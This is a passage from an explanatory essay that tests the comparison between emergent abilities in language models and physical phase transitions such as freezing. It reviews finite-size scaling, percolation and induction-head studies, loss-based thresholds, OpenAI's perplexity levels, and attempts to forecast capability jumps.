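where ΔV is the change in volume on melting and L is the latent heat. For water this gives a drop of about 0.0075°C for each extra atmosphere. There is no established formula of this kind for how better data or a new architecture moves an ability's threshold. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, argue that the claim that new abilities unexpectedly emerge with scale can't be tested, because it doesn't predict which abilities will emerge or when.

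### Why system size matters

Strictly speaking, no finite system has a phase transition. Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, gives the standard argument. Physicists calculate the free energy F of a system from all its possible configurations c:

F = −T ln Z, where Z = Σ e^(−H(c)/T)

Here H(c) is the energy of a configuration and T is the temperature in units of energy. Each term in the sum is positive and changes smoothly with temperature. A finite sum of such terms is also smooth and positive, so F is smooth too. Only an infinite sum can produce a break in F. Physicists still disagreed in 1937 about whether this kind of sum could explain a sharp transition, and the chairman of a meeting in memory of van der Waals put the question to a vote.

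A transition gets sharper as the system grows. For example, if N atomic magnets always point the same way as each other, their average magnetisation in a magnetic field of strength h (in suitable units) is tanh(Nh). This rises from −0.76 to 0.76 as h goes from −1/N to 1/N, so with ten magnets the rise happens over a tenth of the range needed with one. A glass of water contains nearly 10²⁵ molecules, so any blurring of its freezing point is far too small to notice.

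Physicists therefore test a suspected transition by enlarging the system and checking whether the change sharpens. Some nuclear theorists say that atomic nuclei go through phase transitions when their shape changes, but *Emergence* classes these changes as crossovers because a nucleus has a finite number of parts.

This check doesn't carry over to the popular comparison. *Transition of AI Models in dependence of noise* (2025) gives the usual formula for how a property F depends on system size L near a transition:

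F(L) ∝ L^(−λ) f((T − T_c)L^(1/ν))

The control parameter T and the size L are separate quantities, so a researcher can measure the curve against T at one size and again at a larger size. When the control parameter is the number of parameters in the model, each model size gives only one point on the curve, and there is no separate size to vary. The noise study avoids this problem by varying the noise and treating network size as L. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) also keeps its control variable separate from the property it scales up. In Hopfield's model, the control parameter is the ratio of memories to neurons, so a researcher can double both and see whether recall fails more abruptly at 0.14 memories per neuron.

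Near a first-order transition, a small physical system can switch between two phases, so repeated measurements cluster around two values. The small networks that Zhao and colleagues trained split into two groups in a similar way. But the networks were trained separately, whereas the physical measurements come from one system moving between phases. To show a phase transition, researchers would also need to find that the groups separate more cleanly as some independent measure of size increases.

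### Attempts to make the comparison literal

Several researchers have built formal models in which a bigger network crosses a threshold. *A Simple Explanation for the Phase Transition in Large Language Models* (2023) considers a model that keeps a list of candidate texts as it writes. If each wrong candidate leads on average to less than one new wrong candidate, errors die out, and otherwise they multiply. This mathematical threshold is in the error rate. The paper links it to size by assuming that larger models, which can memorise more patterns, are likely to make fewer of these errors. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) treats growth in parameters as a "thermodynamic phase transition" in how much knowledge a network can store, but mentions only preliminary results.

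Sun and Haghighat (2025), in *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model*, tested language models using the O(N) model, a theory of magnets in which each spin is an arrow with N components. They treated each token's vector as a spin, and attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another, as the interaction between spins. This let them calculate an "energy" for a text, which is lower when its tokens interact more strongly. They then had six Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, continue Wikipedia passages for 1,024 tokens at different sampling temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly each token is chosen.

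All six models went from sensible text to nonsense at a temperature of about 1.2. Above that temperature, the energy fell again for the models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but stayed high for those with 7, 14 and 32 billion. Sun and Haghighat conclude that only the large models can recognise their own nonsense, and that this ability emerges at about 7 billion parameters.

The difference in energy is interesting, but the conclusion goes well beyond it. The study didn't test whether any model could tell nonsense from sense, and a measure of how token vectors interact can't establish that by itself. The threshold also rests on only six model sizes, with none between 3 and 7 billion parameters. The Qwen variants for mathematics and coding showed the same pattern, but they belong to the same family, so the threshold at 7 billion could be specific to Qwen.

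*Phase-Transitional Scaling*, the framework that fits abilities with S-shaped curves, covers more abilities. It reports that the complexity of the data accounts for 89% of the variation in the threshold, and that its curves predict new results four times as accurately as power laws. If these results hold up, they would be a step towards the missing formula for how thresholds move. But a good S-curve fit is weak evidence of a phase transition, because any score that starts near zero, rises and levels off near 100% will look roughly like an S. A power law never levels off, so it is easy to outperform on such scores.

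The choice of axis can also create an S-shaped curve. Suppose a score depends on training compute C as C/(C + C₀), where C₀ is a constant. On a linear axis, the score rises fastest at the start and has no threshold. At C₀/100, C₀/10, C₀, 10C₀ and 100C₀, the score is 1%, 9%, 50%, 91% and 99%. A logarithmic axis spaces these five points evenly, so the curve looks flat, then climbs steeply, then levels off. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, note that the transitions in Wei and colleagues' survey appear on a logarithmic scale. A true discontinuity, like the jump in density when water freezes, appears on either axis.

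*Phase-Transitional Scaling* also reports that curves from different architectures collapse onto one. In physics, such a collapse is strong evidence when the same few exponents line up the curves for every system size. The evidence is much weaker if each curve has its own threshold and sharpness, because S-curves that are shifted and stretched separately will overlap anyway. The framework also offers three physical explanations for the S shape, including a blurred transition in a finite system and a random jump over a barrier. A good fit doesn't distinguish between these explanations or rule out an ordinary smooth process, since the success rate of the improving hurdler on Windows on Theory would also follow an S-curve.

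In *Lying Is Just a Phase*, Amin (2026) looks for a transition in how TruthfulQA scores relate to HellaSwag scores across 63 models from 16 families. HellaSwag asks models to choose a sensible ending for a passage, and Amin uses it to measure reasoning. For each pair of neighbouring sizes in a family, Amin divides the change in the TruthfulQA score by the change in the HellaSwag score. The ratio tends to be negative in small models, because truthfulness falls as reasoning improves. It becomes positive above a critical size, but the loss of the eight Pythia models follows a smooth curve throughout.

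This result has a similar weakness, although it doesn't depend on an S-curve. If truthfulness falls and then rises, its slope has to pass through zero at the bottom, however smooth the curve is. Amin's formula makes the ratio proportional to log(N/N_c), where N is the number of parameters and N_c is the critical size. This function is smooth at N_c. The measurements are also rough. For Pythia, the 95% confidence interval for N_c runs from 2.9 to 13.4 billion parameters, and its upper end is larger than any model in the family. Amin counts a model called OLMo as independent confirmation because its ratio is exactly zero, but Amin used OLMo's scores to set the boundary.

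Amin's data are more useful as evidence that thresholds vary. The critical size ranges from 0.12 billion parameters in the OPT family to 7 billion in Falcon. In Phi and Qwen3, which Amin describes as trained on curated data, the ratio is positive at every size tested. Dividing the scores by model width also changes the correlation from negative to positive in all five families checked, though Amin acknowledges that dividing two scores by the same growing number can create a positive correlation on its own.

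### Transitions in sampling temperature

There is better evidence for phase transitions in the text that a single trained model produces. Here the control parameter is the sampling temperature, T. A model gives each possible next token a score z, and chooses it with a probability proportional to e^(z/T). If one token scores two points more than another, it is about 55 times as likely at T = 0.5, 7 times at T = 1 and 2.7 times at T = 2. A formula of the same form gives the probabilities of physical states at a given temperature. But changing T doesn't alter the model's parameters, so such a transition can't explain why larger models gain abilities.

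In *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024) tested for a phase transition by varying the system size, using the length of the text as the size. They generated texts with a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, labelled each word by its part of speech, and measured how strongly the labels were correlated across a text. Below a temperature of about 1, where the model tends to repeat itself, the total correlation grew in proportion to the text's length. Above that temperature, where the text becomes incomprehensible, the correlation levelled off. They found the same pattern in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and in models of five other languages.

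The match with physics is incomplete. A language model chooses each token based on the tokens before it, whereas the physical formula gives the probability of a whole state in equilibrium. Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026) raise this caveat about their own results in *Generative Criticality in Large Language Model Temperature Scaling*, which shows a similar transition in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

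A sharp change with temperature is not always a phase transition either. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, use "phase transition" for any sudden shift in a system's behaviour. With one prompt, the output of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model changed rapidly at temperatures of about 0.02 and 0.5. They write that the change at 0.5 is "perhaps better described as a crossover". They saw a similar change in a simple program that picks words by their overall frequency, with no interaction between words.

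## Abrupt learning inside networks and thresholds in loss

The comparison with freezing water conflates whether a single network changes suddenly during training with whether large networks differ sharply from slightly smaller ones. Wei and colleagues' graphs show only the effect of size, because each point is a separate model that has finished training. To see a change inside one network, researchers save copies of it during training, called checkpoints, and examine them in order.

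### Induction heads

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks in which components called attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head divides a fixed amount of weight among that token and the ones before it, and brings in information from each in proportion to its weight. These weights form the head's attention pattern.

An induction head continues sequences that have appeared before. If a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and now reaches "Ada" again, the induction head attends to the earlier "Lovelace" and makes that word more likely to come next. To find it, the induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer that labels each token with the one before it, so "Lovelace" carries the label "Ada". The mechanism therefore normally needs at least two layers.

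In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic tracked induction heads through training. They also measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which shows how well it uses what it has already read. The heads formed in a short window early in training. Most of the improvement on later tokens came in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump. The researchers called this a "phase change".

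The sudden change happened in models with two or more layers, up to 13 billion parameters, but not in ordinary one-layer models. This is good evidence that a network can reorganise suddenly, but it gives little support to the idea of a threshold scale, since a tiny two-layer model goes through the same change as a large one.

### A graph that suddenly connects

Olsson and colleagues had no theory to predict when their phase change would occur. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* offers such a theory for a much simpler case, a small network learning an invented language.

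The language has a grammar and rules about which words go together. For example, a man can walk but a telephone can't. It contains 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally into ten classes, and each entity has 15% of the properties in its class. The network practised producing sentences, unscrambling shuffled ones and building sentences from given words. Its scores on the narrower tasks began to climb suddenly once it had learned the grammar and the rules about word pairs. The researchers tracked several metrics, including accuracy per token, to rule out all-or-nothing marking as the cause of the climb.

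To explain the timing, they borrowed percolation theory, which studies how a graph becomes connected as it gains links. Their graph has entities in one column and properties in another, with a link for every pair that has appeared together in training. If "man" has appeared with "tall" and "walk", and "woman" with "tall", a chain of links runs from "woman" through "tall" and "man" to "walk". That chain gives the network some basis for predicting that "woman" can appear with "walk". Early in training, the graph consists of small separate clusters, so few such chains exist. At a certain density of links, the clusters merge into one that spans much of the graph, and chains then connect many pairs that have not appeared together.

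A short calculation gives the density. Let a class have E entities and K properties, and let p be the fraction of all possible pairs that the network has seen. An entity has on average pK links to properties, and each property has about pE links back to entities. Going out and back therefore multiplies the number of entities reached by p²EK. Chains die out if this is below 1 and spread if it is above 1, so the threshold is

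p_c = 1/√(EK)

which corresponds to √(EK) links. With 90 entities and 1,800 properties in a class, that is about 400 links out of 162,000 possible pairs. Quadrupling the number of properties doubles the number of links needed. When the researchers changed the regularities in the data, the point at which the skill appeared shifted as their percolation model predicted.

This comes much closer to physics than a graph of benchmark scores does. The density of links is the control parameter, the share of the graph in the largest cluster is the order parameter, and the number of words can vary separately. But percolation is a continuous transition. The largest cluster's share grows quickly from zero at the threshold, as iron's magnetisation does below 770°C, and doesn't jump the way water's density does. The density of links also depends on how much data the model has seen rather than on the model's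 size. And the researchers wrote the language themselves, so they knew exactly what there was to connect, whereas nobody has drawn the corresponding graph for English.

### Ten training runs at each size

The most direct evidence for models trained on ordinary text comes from Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used five sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each size had ten training runs with different random starting points, and each run had 154 checkpoints. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. They counted the ability as present when the model's most likely next token was correct, and looked for the first checkpoint where this happened.

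The timing varied widely between runs of the same size. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, while all ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. Within a run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. That probability is continuous, so the metric argument doesn't explain the jump.

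Baherwani and colleagues then tested whether attention patterns were limiting the model's performance. They ran the same text through the last checkpoint before the ability appeared and the first one after it. They then made chosen heads in the earlier model use the later model's attention patterns, leaving the rest of the earlier model unchanged. Replacing the patterns of up to 16 heads recovered most of the missing performance. In the number task, the important heads included one that attended to the previous token and one that copied, much like the pair of heads behind induction. No single head was enough to recover the performance. They found similar results on pattern completion and on identifying who receives something in a sentence.

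This result links a sudden gain to a specific change inside the network and shows that the change can be small. The earlier model could already do most of the computation and lacked only the right attention pattern.

An experiment with an artificial task suggests why such patterns form suddenly after a long delay. A one-layer network was given 16 random bits and had to produce 16 new ones, each depending on whether three particular input bits had an odd or even sum. There are 560 ways to choose three bits from 16, and finding two of the right three doesn't help predict the output, because the third is equally likely to make the sum odd or even. The loss stayed flat for long periods between drops, and each drop came when the network found the right inputs for one more output. When the researchers nudged the attention heads towards the right bits, the network learned the task smoothly and almost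 immediately.

The study is limited to elementary tasks and models with fewer than a billion parameters. For most of training, the checkpoints are 1,000 steps (about 2 billion tokens) apart, so "abrupt" means within about 1% of the whole run.

A sudden change during training could produce an apparent threshold in model size. Suppose small models take longer on average to learn a pattern, and every model trains for the same number of steps. Many small models will then finish training without learning it, while nearly all large ones will have learned it. A graph of the finished models would show the ability appearing as size increases, although size only changed the probability of learning it within those steps.

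### How sudden steps make a smooth curve

If networks learn skills abruptly, the smooth fall in pretraining loss needs an explanation. Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed one in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of many separate skills, which they call quanta. A network either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the skills roughly in order of how much each reduces the loss. The most useful skills come up constantly in text, and the less useful a skill is, the more rarely it comes up.

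Suppose learning the k-th skill reduces the loss by 1/k². After a model has learned the first n skills, the remaining loss is the sum of all the later terms, which is close to 1/n.

| Skills learned | Loss still to remove | Share of the remaining loss that the last skill removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.095 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0.010 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |

The model learns each skill in one step, but by the hundredth skill the steps are too small to see on a graph of the total loss. If the number of skills a model can learn grows in proportion to its size, the loss follows a power law, as in the scaling laws. The loss can therefore fall smoothly even if the model learns each skill abruptly. Scores on a benchmark that depends on one skill, or on a few learned together, will jump at a point where the overall loss hardly changes.

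A smooth total doesn't prove that the steps exist, because thousands of gradually improving skills would also add up to a smooth curve. The evidence for steps has to come from inside the network, and Baherwani and colleagues see their results as support for the model. If the model is right, though, the popular comparison to freezing is a poor fit, because water freezes as a whole at one temperature, while the network would change in thousands of small pieces, each at its own point.

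### Loss in place of size

The parameter count at which an ability appears varies a lot between models. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), in which Du and colleagues found jumps on MMLU under continuous metrics, gives another example. Meta's LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on MMLU with less than a tenth of the parameters and less training compute because it was trained on more tokens and better-filtered data.

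Du and colleagues proposed plotting scores against pretraining loss. They trained models of several sizes on the same data and tested them throughout training. Models with the same loss got similar scores, whatever their size. On MMLU and a set of school maths problems, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose. They therefore redefined an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss but present in models with lower loss.

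A threshold in loss is more like a freezing point than a threshold in parameter count is, because it held across model sizes. But a loss of 2.2 is meaningful only for a particular corpus and tokenizer. Also, an experimenter can set a temperature directly, whereas loss results from model size, data and training together.

### OpenAI's levels

The idea came up again in November 2026, when OpenAI published loss figures for its own models. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies should compare models by log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) found it "fascinating" how well this measure still correlates with how good models seem in practice.

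overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures from the post. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68. These differences are larger than they look. Turned back into a typical probability for the right token (the geometric mean), 0.99 is 37%, 0.91 is 40%, 0.76 is 47% and 0.69 is 50%.

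OpenAI took the mathematics level, 0.76, from the loss of a model that had already turned out to be good at mathematics, and nobody is known to have named that figure beforehand. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted where on the scale each capability would appear. The window from 0.70 to 0.68 is a real prediction, since OpenAI published it in advance, but it is a weak one. OpenAI didn't specify which capabilities would appear, so almost any impressive result could count as a success.

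Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This bend need not indicate a phase transition, because the horizontal axis is the date. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem, which released two years of research progress at once. That would bend the curve without an unusual change inside a network. Raschka would like to see the same figures plotted against training compute, which would be a better test.

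The measurements may also be less exact than they look. Don't Worry About the Vase questions whether the figures correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer cuts the same text into 10% fewer tokens, a model's loss per token rises from 0.90 to 1.00 even if it predicts the text equally well. The test text is also a small sample of OpenAI's own code.

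A more serious problem for fixed loss levels is that abilities can change a lot while loss barely changes. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers.

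Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured this for models whose parameters anyone can download. At a fixed loss, their capability scores still rose about half as fast as those of the best such models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%).

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), made the same point in reply to OpenAI in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, so a limit based on loss would give companies a reason to rely more on that stage. For the comparison with freezing, this means that a threshold in loss moves too. A model that fails at some loss today may succeed at the same loss next year if training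 after pretraining improves.

### Forecasting a jump

A freezing point lets people predict when water will freeze. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues tried to make a similar prediction for language models. They found that fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of one task, makes the jump in performance appear in smaller models, and that more examples shift it further. They fine-tuned small models on different amounts of data, fitted a curve to how the threshold moved, and used it to estimate where the threshold would lie without fine-tuning. On established benchmarks, this method predicted whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

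That is a real forecast, but it extends only a short way ahead in compute. For comparison, GPT-3's two largest versions differ almost 14-fold in compute. The method also requires someone to have thought of the task and collected examples of it.

Broad measures of progress are easier to extrapolate. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single capability index. The best score rose from about 145 in March 2025 to about 159 in March 2026, and the trend since September 2024 has been roughly 14 points a year. But progress sped up when reasoning models arrived, on three of the four measures Epoch AI checked. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 also beat the trend, with a score of 174 in November 2026.

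Single benchmarks can look quite different. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI also runs, the best score was about 5% when it launched in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

Steady improvement can produce a rise like that. The problems on a benchmark tend to be of similar difficulty, so a model improving at a constant rate goes from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them as it passes through that narrow range. If the odds of solving a typical problem grow by the same factor every month, and the score goes from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months, then the scores at five evenly spaced times would be 5%, 22%, 59%, 89% and 98%. The same models' scores would rise more slowly on a test with a wider spread of difficulty.

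The horizontal axis is again the date, and the models along it differ in size, data, reinforcement learning and reasoning time. The index can't settle the matter either, because averaging many benchmarks would smooth out a jump in any one ability, just as total loss smooths out the learning of a single skill.
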